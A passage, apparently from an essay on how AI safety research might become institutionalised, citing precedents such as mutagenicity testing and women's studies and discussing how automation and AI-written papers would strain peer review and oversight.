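The objection is weaker on slower forecasts, because institutions don't always take decades to form. Mutagenicity testing entered federal law seven years after the founding of the Environmental Mutagen Society. Frickel told Muehlhauser that universities began creating degree programmes in women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s, soon after the protests of the 1960s. Public funders may be able to adapt too. AI Forge's projects, for example, are to last no more than a year, and its managers plan to revise the list of 15 research challenges every six months.

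Automation would also affect the three outcomes differently. It threatens the academic subfield most, since a department has less reason to train people for work that a machine does better. But it would make checking research more important. AAAI needed a programme committee of more than 28,000 people for its 2026 conference, nearly three times the previous year's number. If AI systems write a growing share of safety papers, human referees won't be able to keep up, and conferences will have to rely on AI reviewers whose judgement somebody has to check. This is the problem of scalable oversight applied to the field's own literature. A testing profession could survive more easily, because a regulator can let machines run the tests and still hold a named person responsible for the results.
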